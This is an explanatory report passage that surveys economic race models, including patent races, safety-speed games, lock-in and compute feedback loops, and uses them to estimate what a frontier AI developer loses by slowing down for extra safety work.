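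Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the research group that built the tool, calls this risk compensation and compares it to the way seat belts can encourage riskier driving. Competing developers may undo all of the safety benefit, whereas drivers usually undo only part of it. But a developer already at its performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive, can't trade the extra safety for performance, so the breakthrough lowers the risk. Small safety improvements may help most when developers are careless, because careless developers are more likely to be at the boundary.

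Gan's calibrated model suggests that developers would undo about a quarter of the benefit of more productive safety research. If that productivity rose by 25 percent and nobody changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Racing developers would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

Cheaper compute has a less obvious effect, because developers can spend it on either safety or performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled the choice with two production formulas:

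performance = B × (research compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^δ

A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and δ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

Suppose a fall in chip prices lets a developer double both kinds of compute. Its performance grows by a factor of 2^β, and its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − βδ), so safety improves if α is larger than βδ and gets worse if α is smaller. With α and β both at one half, the break-even value of δ is 1. If the odds of avoiding disaster start at 9, they rise to 10.7 (a chance of about 91 percent) when δ is 0.5 and fall to 7.6 (88 percent) when δ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition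 decides the outcome when two identical competitors can change how they divide their compute.

Nobody knows the value of δ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which some measures of safety improved steadily with compute. But those experiments used language models from 2021 and 2022, and systems that can outwit their testers may be much harder to make safe.

The same model covers subsidies for a single developer, such as a discount on cloud computing. A very large subsidy makes disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. This result requires a prize of fixed size, since otherwise the favoured developer would still want more performance for its own sake. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely. Even subsidising the more careful of two developers can raise the risk if it is only somewhat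 more careful, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these results on a computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

A modest discount on compute would be enough to keep the restrained developer level with its rivals. If it paid 10 percent less than they do, the same budget would buy a ninth more chips. Devoting 45 percent of that larger total to research would provide as much compute as 50 percent did before, so the 18-day delay would disappear.

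### Is the AI contest steep or flat?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a contest to be steep when a technology extends an existing one and everybody understands how effort turns into progress, and flat early on, when nobody is sure what will work. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US government to forecast how long the work would take. It greatly increased funding and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The history fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the United States also entered the Second World War in those years.

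By this standard, the research side of the AI race looks fairly steep. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which the performance of neural networks rose predictably with compute, and a developer that knows what its next model needs can plan for it. The commercial side looks flatter because customers can switch to a later model, which is Gan's reason for allowing intermediate values of κ. Research may be predictable enough to show who will arrive first, but that developer would still have to win the market. If arriving first were enough to win the prize, for example through control of AI that builds its own successors, only the steepness of the research race would matter.

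Gan chose the value of 0.075 to make 50 percent research an equilibrium in a race with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It isn't a measurement of the market, so it doesn't settle the matter. Developers would slow down in a race that dangerous unless they had a strong incentive to continue, and κ is set high enough to provide one. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, a much weaker incentive is enough, and Gan's equations imply a κ of only about 0.01. The fit also can't separate κ from the size of the prize. Halving the prize's share of the total value would double κ, but the restrained developer's loss would still be about 1.5 percent because it depends mainly on the product of the two.

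Extreme values of κ can't be ruled out just by looking at how developers behave. With κ doubled, developers in Gan's model put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows, and with κ halved they put in only 8 percent. Real developers do neither, but the model leaves out customer revenue, which would keep a real developer well below 95 percent however steep the contest was. Likewise, frontier developers do some safety work, but this doesn't refute the Armstrong model's all-or-nothing rule, because customers, regulators or their own convictions may give them other reasons to do it.

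A better check is to apply the chosen κ to a delay that is easier to judge than 18 days. With κ at 0.075, a developer that arrived a year after two rivals that arrived together would still have a 17 percent chance of the prize and would lose only a quarter of its expected value. With κ at 0.3, its chance would be about 1 percent. Anyone who finds the results at 0.075 too generous also has reason to doubt the 1.5 percent loss for the 18-day delay, which uses the same κ.

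## Choosing a race model: patent races that unfold over time

A real developer makes many choices during a race and can watch its rivals and change its plans, which a model with a single choice leaves out. Since the late 1970s, economists have modelled races that unfold over time, mostly with firms competing for a patent. In these models, the value of a small lead depends on how effort turns into progress and on how much rivals can see of one another.

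### Research as a lottery

In the simplest patent race, research works like a lottery with a draw at every moment. Each firm chooses how hard to work, and its effort sets its arrival rate, which is its chance of a breakthrough per unit of time. The first firm to make the breakthrough takes the prize. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) contains one of the earliest versions of this model. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde published another in 1980, as did Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz.

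Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that compares these models, gives a simple formula for each firm's chance of winning. Call firm i's arrival rate x and the total for all firms X. The chance that firm i has found nothing by month t is e^(−xt), and the chance that nobody has is e^(−Xt). For firm i to win at that moment, the race must still be open and firm i must succeed in the next instant, which has a probability of x × e^(−Xt) per unit of time. Adding this up over all possible moments gives

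chance of winning = x/X

A firm's chance of winning is therefore its share of the total arrival rate. If arrival rates are proportional to research compute, the restrained developer has a rate of 0.9 against 1 for each rival, and its chance falls from 33.3 percent to 0.9 ÷ 2.9, or 31.0 percent. If they are proportional to the square root of compute, its chance is 32.2 percent. With Gan's prize, the developer loses 3.4 percent of its expected value in the first case and 1.7 percent in the second. The formula is Tullock's ratio form with an exponent of 1, so the lottery is one reason to expect a flat contest.

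The three models differ in when firms pay for research. Firms pay a lump sum at the start in Loury's model and in Dasgupta and Stiglitz's, but in Lee and Wilde's they keep paying until one of them wins. An extra rival makes each firm work less in Loury's model, because the firm is less likely to recover its lump sum, but harder in Lee and Wilde's, because the firm expects less from a long race and so gains more by winning now. Frontier developers pay in both ways, with multi-year contracts for chips and monthly salaries for researchers.

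All these models assume that a firm's past research does not affect its chance of success. A firm that has worked for two years without success is no more likely to succeed next month than a newcomer that works equally hard. Vickers objects that nobody can be ahead in such a model, so it is hardly a model of a race.

The assumption makes temporary restraint seem to reduce a developer's chance of winning very little. Suppose that three equal developers expect the race to last 18 months on average, and one of them stops all research for the first month. Its rivals have a 3.6 percent chance of finishing while it is idle. If they don't, it resumes level with them, so its chance of winning falls only from 33.3 to 32.1 percent. Even with a year's pause, it would be 21 percent.

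The lottery also depends heavily on luck. For the race to last 18 months on average, each developer working alone would need 54 months on average, with a standard deviation of 54 months. That much randomness is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement that AI developers get from adding compute.

### How a tiny lag can end a race

Restraint looks far more dangerous when progress accumulates and everyone can see it. Christopher Harris and John Vickers worked out the argument in 1985. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a textbook chapter by the economist Martin Osborne, simplifies their model to two players who take turns moving towards a finish line. On each turn a player can stay put at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The prize is worth between 6 and 7, and no luck is involved. We can work out what sensible players would do by starting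 near the finish and reasoning backwards.

1. If both players are within two steps of the finish, whoever moves next goes straight there and wins.
2. Suppose player A is two steps from the finish and player B is three. B can't finish in one turn, and if B moves closer, A will finish on the next turn. B would be paying to lose, so B stays put. A can then take its two steps one at a time, for a total cost of 2 instead of 4.
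3. Suppose both players are three steps away and A moves first. A takes one step, which puts the players in the position just described, and B gives up.

B spends nothing and loses the whole prize because it is one step behind. A doesn't need to hurry, because the threat of a sprint is enough to keep B from trying. Sprinting would raise A's total spending from 3 to 5, so a limit on A's borrowing could leave it unable to carry out the threat. A frontier developer has a similar problem if all its chips are in use, since it would have to take compute from customers or safety work to sprint.

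In the full model, as Vickers explains, a player's strength depends on its distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A developer that is slightly behind can therefore still make its rivals give up if it makes much more progress with each chip.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that the chance of stumbling on the breakthrough first isn't enough to save the laggard. In their first model, a firm's arrival rate rises with its experience, meaning the time it has spent on research. Two firms work at the same fixed pace, and one started slightly earlier. The prize is large enough to pay for one firm's research, but not for both firms' if they both continue to the end.

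If both firms stayed in the race, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing was profitable even against an active rival. It would then be certain to stay, so the follower, still short of that point, would expect a loss and quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out at the start to avoid spending money for nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption (epsilon-preemption) because even a tiny head start is enough, and ε is the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

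In a race of this kind, the restrained developer's 18 days would eliminate its chance of winning the prize, which accounts for half of its expected value in Gan's model. But this result holds only if the market can't support all the competitors. Frontier developers earn money from customers during the race, and a developer that expects to keep a decent business after losing has a reason to continue. The condition is more likely to hold if sales grow too slowly to cover the companies' chip bills.

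### What keeps a laggard in the race

The result also requires that the follower can never overtake the leader in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues removed this condition by splitting the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary discovery, such as a workable design, before it can start on the final product. A follower that gets lucky in the first stage takes the lead, and the former leader may then quit. The follower may therefore stay in the race, but only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite. A fair chance of a lucky win isn't enough when both firms would lose money by continuing to the end.

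Harris and Vickers extended this approach in 1987 to races with many random stages, in which firms can vary their effort. Doraszelski writes in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003) that the follower in such models stays active but invests less than the leader, and so tends to fall further behind. Vickers's thesis includes a related tug-of-war model, in which the first firm to get a certain number of stages ahead wins the prize. The firms work hardest when they are level, and both ease off considerably once one has a lead.

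The number of stages matters because luck averages out over many of them. Suppose the restrained developer faces a single rival, works at 95 percent of its speed, and neither reacts to the other's progress. If each stage ends at a random time, as in Loury's lottery, the restrained developer's chance of winning is 48.7 percent with one stage, 45.5 percent with ten and 35.9 percent with a hundred. Working slightly slower than a rival therefore has little effect on the chance of winning when the race depends on one or two breakthroughs, but a large effect when it consists of many small advances.

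Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms move at the same time and see each other's progress one turn late. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and taking one step in a turn costs 1 while taking two costs 3. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If they finish on the same turn after equal total progress, each has an even chance of the prize.

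If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would take the cheap single step, but then the follower could sprint and draw level. If the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have no need to sprint. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. Each sprints 40 percent of the time, and the follower has a 12 percent chance of winning the prize. Its expected profit is still zero, because its expected winnings only just cover the cost of its sprints.

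A follower two steps behind gives up because it can't catch up before the leader notices. If the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks towards zero, even the smallest gap makes the follower quit. The outcome therefore depends on whether a firm can close the gap before its rival can react.

Doraszelski's model can make the follower work harder than the leader. A firm's arrival rate depends on both its current effort and the knowledge it has built up:

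arrival rate = λ × current effort + γ × knowledge^ψ

The constants λ (lambda) and γ (gamma) measure how much each source contributes, and ψ (psi) determines whether extra knowledge becomes more or less useful as it accumulates. When γ is zero, only current effort counts and the race is a lottery again. When γ is positive, the leader's knowledge gives it a good chance of success even if it reduces its effort. Doraszelski solved the model numerically and found that the leader does reduce its effort, so the follower eventually outworks it. The follower may work less than the leader early on, but only if knowledge has increasing returns.

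Companies that fall behind sometimes try to catch up. In one of Doraszelski's examples, the small company Transmeta introduced a power-saving chip in 2000, and Intel responded by promising a matching version of its own processor the next year. Doraszelski also cites four empirical studies, published between 1973 and 1997, in which at least some firms that were behind tried to catch up.

### A race with a safety choice in every round

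Patent-race models usually describe how hard each firm works and leave out safety. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) makes safety the main choice in a race between two teams that lasts for many rounds. In each round a team plays SAFE, which costs c and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, s. The teams also share an income of b from products already on the market, in proportion to their speeds. A team's payoff in a single round is as follows.

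| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays SAFE | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Team plays UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

The first team to finish wins a prize, B, and teams that finish together share it. At safe speed, the race lasts W rounds on average. A team that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Unlike the catastrophe in the Armstrong model, this disaster doesn't harm the rival.

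Han and colleagues compare teams that are always safe with teams that are always unsafe. Spreading the prize over the rounds gives each team's average payoff per round:

- both safe: B/(2W) + b/2 − c
- safe against unsafe: b/(s + 1) − c
- unsafe against safe: (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1))
- both unsafe: (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + b/2)

The prize is multiplied by s for unsafe teams because they reach it in fewer rounds. A safe team never wins the prize against an unsafe rival, even if the rival is only slightly faster.

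The formulas show why the length of the race matters. Suppose the prize is 10,000, income is 40 a round, precautions cost 4 a round, and unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but have a 60 percent risk of disaster.

| Average payoff per round | Race of 10 rounds | Race of 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 516 | 21 |
| Safe against unsafe | 12 | 12 |
| Unsafe against safe | 610 | 16 |
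| Both unsafe | 308 | 11 |

A team does better by being unsafe in the short race and safe in the long race, whatever its rival does. In the short race, both teams would still earn more if both were safe (516 each) than if both were unsafe (308 each). In the long race, the prize is worth only 10 a round, so steady income matters more, and an unsafe team risks all of that income for a slightly larger share of it.

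When the prize is far larger than everything else, the outcome depends only on s and p. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent in the example. Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. Under that assumption, safety spreads reliably only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Between these two values, teams drift into unsafe development even though they would all do better if everyone were safe.

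The two rivals in the running example do research about 5 percent faster than the restrained developer. If we treat them as the unsafe teams, s is only 1.05, and the range in which competition leads to the worse outcome runs from about 5 to 68 percent. The range stays wide because even a 5 percent advantage in speed wins the whole prize. The Armstrong model has the same all-or-nothing rule, and this model's pessimistic results for short races depend on it.

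In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Han and colleagues found that adding this strategy doesn't make their race safer, probably because the copier falls behind in the first round, then moves at the same speed as its rival and never catches up.

### Patent races in the laboratory

Economists have tested some of these predictions by paying volunteers to act as competing firms. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind, and the race did not become more like a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the end, as the theory predicts, but players generally tended to invest more as they progressed.

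A later experiment, Kassab and Xie's (2025) *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found more discouragement. It varied who started ahead and how far the players were from the finish. On average, players invested most when level, somewhat less when leading and least when following, and those who started behind were less likely to win. Players moved closer to the theoretical equilibrium in the second half of the sessions, so differences in practice may explain part of the disagreement with Zizzo. Players also invested more after a round in which they had benefited from spillovers.

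The race to develop frontier AI may have no single finish line. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races that go on indefinitely and offer many prizes, using both theory and an experiment. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether firms keep competing or one becomes entrenched as leader. Players in the experiment were much less sensitive to these changes than the theory predicts, and in most versions the race tended towards an entrenched leader.

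These experiments give little support to the idea that any lag makes a competitor quit at once, but they suggest that a lag can last. They are weaker evidence of what a safety tax would do to a company, because volunteers playing for small sums don't have investors who might withdraw their money. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also let players choose between speed and safety, which none of these three experiments did.

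### Which race is frontier AI in?

Frontier AI resembles each of these races in some way. A developer builds on its earlier models, data and code, so a pure lottery, where past work doesn't count, is a poor description. The lottery fits better if the race depends on a few ideas that nobody has had yet. If a developer expects to win mainly by adding compute, its race is closer to Osborne's, where each step has a known cost.

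Repeated releases resemble a race in stages. Each new model gives a laggard a chance to leapfrog the leader, and brings in income, like the b in Han's race, even if the developer never wins a final prize. How much a small difference in speed matters depends on what the releases lead to. If they are many small steps towards AI that builds its own successors, luck averages out and a 5 percent difference in speed matters more. If each release is largely a new competition for customers, one late model does limited damage.

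Public benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, show developers and investors who is ahead. This makes the race more like those in which firms that fall behind get discouraged. But benchmark scores mostly describe released models, and developers often have better ones in-house. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this as a fixed delay before rivals can observe a firm's new capabilities. A longer delay lets a firm that abandons mutual restraint build a larger lead before anyone can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

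This secrecy both helps and hurts the restrained developer. If models typically stay in-house for a month or more, rivals can't tell from released models whether the developer is 18 days behind, so they can't safely relax. But the developer can't see whether its rivals have sped up either. It also loses part of the protection of secrecy if it announces that it has doubled its safety share, because rivals can then estimate its delay without seeing its models.

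The lottery's 31 or 32 percent is probably too high for the restrained developer's chance of winning, because the lottery leaves out accumulated progress. Zero is much too low, because developers regularly trail the best available AI model by weeks or months and keep investing, which they would not do if any visible lag meant losing the race.

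## Adding increasing returns: when a small lag grows

In the race models discussed so far, a developer that falls behind keeps the same resources for catching up, which is why the restrained developer's lag in Gan's model never exceeds about four weeks. A real developer pays for its compute with sales, or with money from investors who watch its sales. If a slightly weaker model brings in less revenue, the developer has fewer chips to train its next model, and a lag of 18 days could grow to several months.

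The idea that being ahead helps a firm get further ahead is old. According to *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's profile of the economist who did most to popularise the idea, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that a market with increasing returns would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but couldn't work out which firm that would be. Economists have since described several mechanisms, which differ in what a lagging firm loses.

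### Following the crowd

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled customers who choose between two technologies, A and B, one customer after another. Half of them naturally prefer A, the other half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, so a customer compares

natural value + (gain per earlier adopter × number of earlier adopters)

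for the two technologies and takes the higher. Suppose that customers value their natural favourite 10 points above the alternative, and that each earlier adopter adds 1 point. While neither technology is more than 10 adopters ahead, all customers choose their favourite and the gap moves up or down at random. Once A is 11 ahead, even customers who would naturally prefer B choose A. So does everyone after them, and the gap can only widen. Arthur called this lock-in.

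Before lock-in, a small lag only modestly reduces a technology's chance of winning the market. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, treats the gap between the technologies like a gambler's winnings. The usual formula for such gambles gives technology B a 45 percent chance of winning if it is one adopter behind and 27 percent if it is five behind. After lock-in, B has no chance, and a small subsidy can't change that.

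*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the argument, pointed out that both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption eventually level off. The model also assumes that customers never switch and that nobody owns either technology or sets its price. AI customers can often change supplier within weeks, and AI companies can cut prices when they fall behind, so lock-in should be harder to reach in the AI market.

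Expectations can hurt a laggard even sooner. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) studied network effects, which make a product worth more to each user when more people use it, as with telephones. The effect can also be indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software, or it can come from more people knowing how to repair the product.

In this model, customers guess how many others will choose each product before they buy, and in equilibrium their guesses are right. Katz and Shapiro found that the same products and costs can lead to different outcomes. An even split is always possible. If network effects are strong enough, one firm can also end up with the whole market because everyone expected it to. A firm can then lose customers who have no complaint about its product. Announcing a slowdown might hurt the restrained developer more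 than the 18 days themselves, if businesses took it as a sign that everybody else was about to leave.

Compatibility largely removes this danger. When rival products work together, all their users form one network, and the size of a firm's own customer base no longer matters. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with small networks tend to want compatibility and firms with large ones tend to resist it. Most people who ask an AI model to write code don't need their colleagues to use the same model, so network effects in AI are probably mostly indirect, coming from the tools and business software that connect to each model. If a company can swap one model for another without rebuilding its software, a lagging developer also benefits from its rivals' popularity.

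### Learning from sales and from users

Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modelled two firms that improve with practice, so their costs fall as they sell more. The firms set prices for one buyer at a time, and buyers' tastes differ. Under some conditions the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and its chance rises with the length of its lead. Both results hold, for instance, if the firms care either very little or a great deal about future profits. But Cabral and Riordan also constructed examples in which neither result holds, so a learning curve doesn't guarantee that a lead will grow.

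The laggard in this model becomes less likely to win each future sale. If it also has running costs that it could avoid by closing, it may leave the market, and the leader may cut prices to drive it out. When a lead grows in this way, both firms would be better off without the learning curve, presumably because they cut prices so much while competing for the lead.

AI developers also learn from their users. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe a data feedback loop in which prompts, corrections and patterns of use help a developer improve its model, which then attracts more users. Rare requests are especially valuable because a developer can hardly anticipate them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models competition between developers and finds three market outcomes, depending on how strong this loop is.

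Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguished two kinds of learning. When a firm learns from all its users together, as a map service learns about traffic, the firm that wins the market in one period keeps it in every later period. When it learns about each user separately, as a thermostat learns one household's habits, that user finds it harder to leave. A lagging developer would lose data in the first case. In the second, it would struggle to attract its rivals' customers but would keep its own more easily.

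Data usually stops improving a product at some point, and a firm that starts with less of it can still win. For example, suppose an incumbent's product is worth 10 to customers in every period and no longer improves with data. An entrant's product is worth 6 at first and gains 1 for each period in which people use it, up to a maximum of 12. In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, the winner is the firm that offers more value over time, with later periods counting for less. If each period counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, the entrant's product has an average value of 10.2, so the entrant wins by subsidising its first customers. If each counts for only 80 percent, the average is just under 9 and the incumbent keeps the market. The entrant therefore needs patient investors as well as a product that will eventually be better. In a later policy article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu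 and Wright conclude that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to cause lock-in.

### Can a laggard buy its way back?

The best-known critics of lock-in are the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* takes up an example of Arthur's in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, although B becomes the better choice once enough people use it. Arthur's customers pick A and get stuck with it. Liebowitz and Margolis object that a technology usually has an owner with an interest in preventing this. The owner of B can pay early customers to choose it and recover the money from later ones.

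They illustrate the point with the same payoffs, applied to companies choosing between city A, which has the better start, and city B, which is the better city. If 100 companies will eventually move, a landowner in A can afford at most 1,450 in subsidies to attract them, while a landowner in B can afford up to 2,090 and so can outbid the one in A.

Their main historical case is the contest between Betamax and VHS, two incompatible video recorder formats. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, the electronics company RCA launched a VHS recorder that could record for four hours, twice as long as the Betamax. Within months, VHS was outselling Beta in the United States. Even in a market with network effects, Sony's long head start mattered less than being able to record a whole football game on one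 tape. It probably helped VHS that most households had yet to buy a recorder.

This is less reassuring for the restrained developer than it looks. Liebowitz and Margolis were mainly disputing the claim that markets get stuck with inferior technologies when a better outcome was achievable. They accept that chance may decide between two equally good technologies. Society then loses nothing, but the company that owned the losing technology may lose its whole business. Their remedy also works best for a laggard whose product will eventually be better, since investors can expect to recover their subsidies. A developer that plans to stay slightly behind its rivals has a weaker case for investment, unless customers will pay for its safety work.

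### How revenue turns into better models

For a frontier developer, the most important source of increasing returns may be the loop in which revenue buys compute, compute yields better models, and better models bring in more revenue. How much a lag grows depends on how much of it carries over at each step.

The link from better models to revenue is probably the hardest to determine. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each improvement in quality raises customers' willingness to pay by less than the last, as it would for an ordinary technology, but allows that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might assume each raises it by more. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers who choose their capabilities and then their prices, and finds that competition can make revenue respond less to capability as both developers scale up.

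Both results concern general improvements in AI models. The restrained developer has a different problem, because customers compare its model with others available at the same time. If every customer bought the best model for the money, as in Hagiu and Wright's economic model, a tiny difference in quality could lead them all to switch to a rival, even if nobody would pay much extra for better AI overall. Compute shortages lessen this effect, because a rival whose chips are all in use can't take on many new customers, and a developer with more demand than it can serve can replace some of the customers it loses.

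For the lag to grow, lower revenue must then lead to less compute. Multi-year contracts delay this effect, so a bad quarter may not reduce a developer's chips until a model or two later. Investors can weaken the effect by covering a shortfall, or strengthen it if they read a small lag as the start of a decline and refuse to pay for the next round of chips.

Diminishing returns weaken the link from compute to capability. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a small percentage shortfall in chips causes a percentage shortfall in capability roughly half as large.

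Choi and colleagues describe a second loop, the intelligence feedback loop, in which a developer with better internal models uses them to write code and do research, and so builds the next model faster. A lag can grow through this loop even if no customer notices it. They cite the argument that the loop could let the leading developer pull steadily away from its competitors.

Spillovers work against both loops, because the further behind the restrained developer is, the more it can learn from its rivals.

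### A small model of a growing lag

A simple model, invented here purely as an illustration, combines these effects into one number. Divide the restrained developer's capability by that of its rivals and call the result r, so that r is 1 when they are level. Let τ (tau) be the slowdown that extra safety work causes in each generation of models, and let θ be the compounding exponent. Then

r in the next generation = (1 − τ) × (r now)^θ

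τ is how much slower the restrained developer's research is than its rivals', about 5 percent in the running example. Capability is measured on a scale where quadrupling the research compute behind a model doubles its capability.

Suppose τ is zero and the developer starts at 90 percent of its rivals' level. After one generation, it is at 95 percent if θ is 0.5, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95. It stays at 90 percent if θ is 1 and drops to 88 percent if θ is 1.2.

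Now add the slowdown. If r settles at some level, that level must reproduce itself, so r = (1 − τ) × r^θ. Dividing both sides by r^θ and solving gives

r = (1 − τ)^(1/(1 − θ))

When θ is below 1, the developer moves towards this level wherever it starts. With θ at 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the developer settles at 0.95², or about 90 percent of its rivals' capability. With θ at 0.9, the exponent is 10 and it settles at about 60 percent.

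When θ is exactly 1, there is no such level. Each generation multiplies r by 0.95, so the developer is at 60 percent after ten generations and still falling.

When θ is above 1, the formula gives a tipping point instead. With θ at 1.2, the exponent is −5 and the result is 1.29. A developer that began 29 percent ahead would stay there, because the advantage from its lead would just offset the slowdown in each generation. A developer with a bigger lead could do the extra safety work and still pull away, while one with a smaller lead, or none, would fall behind at an increasing pace. A developer that started even with its rival would be at 26 percent of the rival's level after ten generations.

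| θ | After 3 generations | After 10 generations | In the long run | After 10 generations, if only the first was slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 72% | 60% | 98% |
| 1 | 86% | 60% | towards zero | 95% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 26% | towards zero | 77% |

If the rivals' capability doubles every year on this scale, as it would with the compute growth Gan assumes, a developer at 90 percent is a little under two months behind, one at 60 percent is nine months behind, and one at 26 percent is almost two years behind. With θ at zero, the developer would stay at 95 percent permanently, which is the four-week ceiling from Gan's race model.

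The differences take time to appear. If a generation lasts six months, an 18-month race has only three generations, and the restrained developer finishes at between 83 and 91 percent whichever of these four values is right, a lag of roughly one and a half to three months. Someone who expects a short race for a single prize can therefore worry less about θ than someone who expects a decade of competition for customers.

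### One slow generation or many

The last column of the table covers a developer that does the extra safety work for one generation and then returns to full speed. Ten generations later, its lag has vanished if θ is 0.5, is still 5 percent if θ is 1, and has grown to 23 percent if θ is 1.2.

A permanent slowdown is a series of such one-off costs, each of which has had a different length of time to fade or grow. Taking logarithms makes this exact. After n generations,

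log r = log(1 − τ) × (1 + θ + θ² + … + θ^(n−1))

The 1 stands for the most recent slowdown, which has had no time to change, and the last term stands for the oldest. If θ is below 1, the effects of old slowdowns fade and the total stops growing. If θ is above 1, the oldest slowdown adds the most to the total, so a developer that must do a fixed amount of extra safety work would lose less by doing it late. The delay may be bad for safety, since early research protects every later model.

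θ also determines whether a developer can change its mind. Suppose the restrained developer gives up its extra safety work after three generations because it is losing ground. With θ at 0.5, it has almost caught up two or three generations later. With θ at 1.2, it was at 83 percent when it stopped and will be at 51 percent by the tenth generation, even though it now does no more safety work than its rivals. It would have to outspend them on research just to stop falling. Trying restraint for a year and seeing what happens is a reasonable plan in the first case and a dangerous one in the second.

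A θ above 1 also weakens the case against restraint a little. Three developers that were exactly level couldn't stay that way, because a lucky training run or one popular product would grow into a lead whether or not anybody did extra safety work. Each developer would start with roughly a one-in-three chance of surviving as the leader, so restraint would reduce that chance rather than give up a secure place in the market.

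### What determines θ

In the illustration, θ breaks down into the links described above:

θ = (customer response × spending response × research response + direct feedback) × (1 − leakage)

Customer response is the percentage fall in revenue when a model is 1 percent less capable than its rivals. Spending response is the percentage fall in compute when revenue is 1 percent lower, and research response is the percentage fall in capability when research compute is 1 percent lower. Direct feedback is the part of a lag that passes directly to the next model because a weaker model helps less with research. Leakage is the share of the gap that spillovers close in each generation. It also reduces the effect of τ, because spillovers make up part of each new slowdown.

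Under the square-root rule, the research response is 0.5. If a developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, the spending response is 1. With no direct feedback and no leakage, θ then reaches 1 when the customer response is 2. A customer response of 2 means that a model 5 percent less capable than its rivals brings in about 10 percent less revenue.

That threshold varies a good deal with the other assumptions. If investors cover half of any shortfall, the spending response falls to 0.5 and the customer response would have to be 4. With direct feedback of 0.5 and a spending response of 1, a customer response of 1 would be enough. If a quarter of the gap also leaked away in each generation, the customer response would have to be about 1.7. Because the links multiply, a developer with very demanding customers can still have a θ below 1 if its investors are patient or its rivals can't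 keep secrets. Estimating θ requires evidence on whether leads in AI have grown or faded.

θ probably isn't constant either. Customers who insist on the best model are the first to leave a developer that falls behind, and those who remain are more likely to care about price, reliability or the trouble of switching. The customer response may therefore be high for a developer a few weeks behind and much lower for one that is a year behind. In that case a lag would grow quickly at first and then level off, and the developer would end up as a smaller company with cheaper models, well above the 26 percent that a constant θ of 1.2 implies. A strong intelligence feedback loop would push the other way, because the help that researchers get from their models doesn't depend on which customers have stayed.

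## Estimating how strongly leads grow or fade in AI

Nobody has measured the compounding exponent θ directly, but there is evidence on most of the links that determine it, and public records show how far trailing developers have been behind the leaders.

Much of this evidence gives lags in months, while θ describes a gap in relative capability. The relative gap depends on both the lag and the pace of progress. If capability doubles every year, a developer two months behind has 89 percent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every six months, that developer has 79 percent. The relative gap can therefore grow as progress speeds up, even if the lag in months stays constant.

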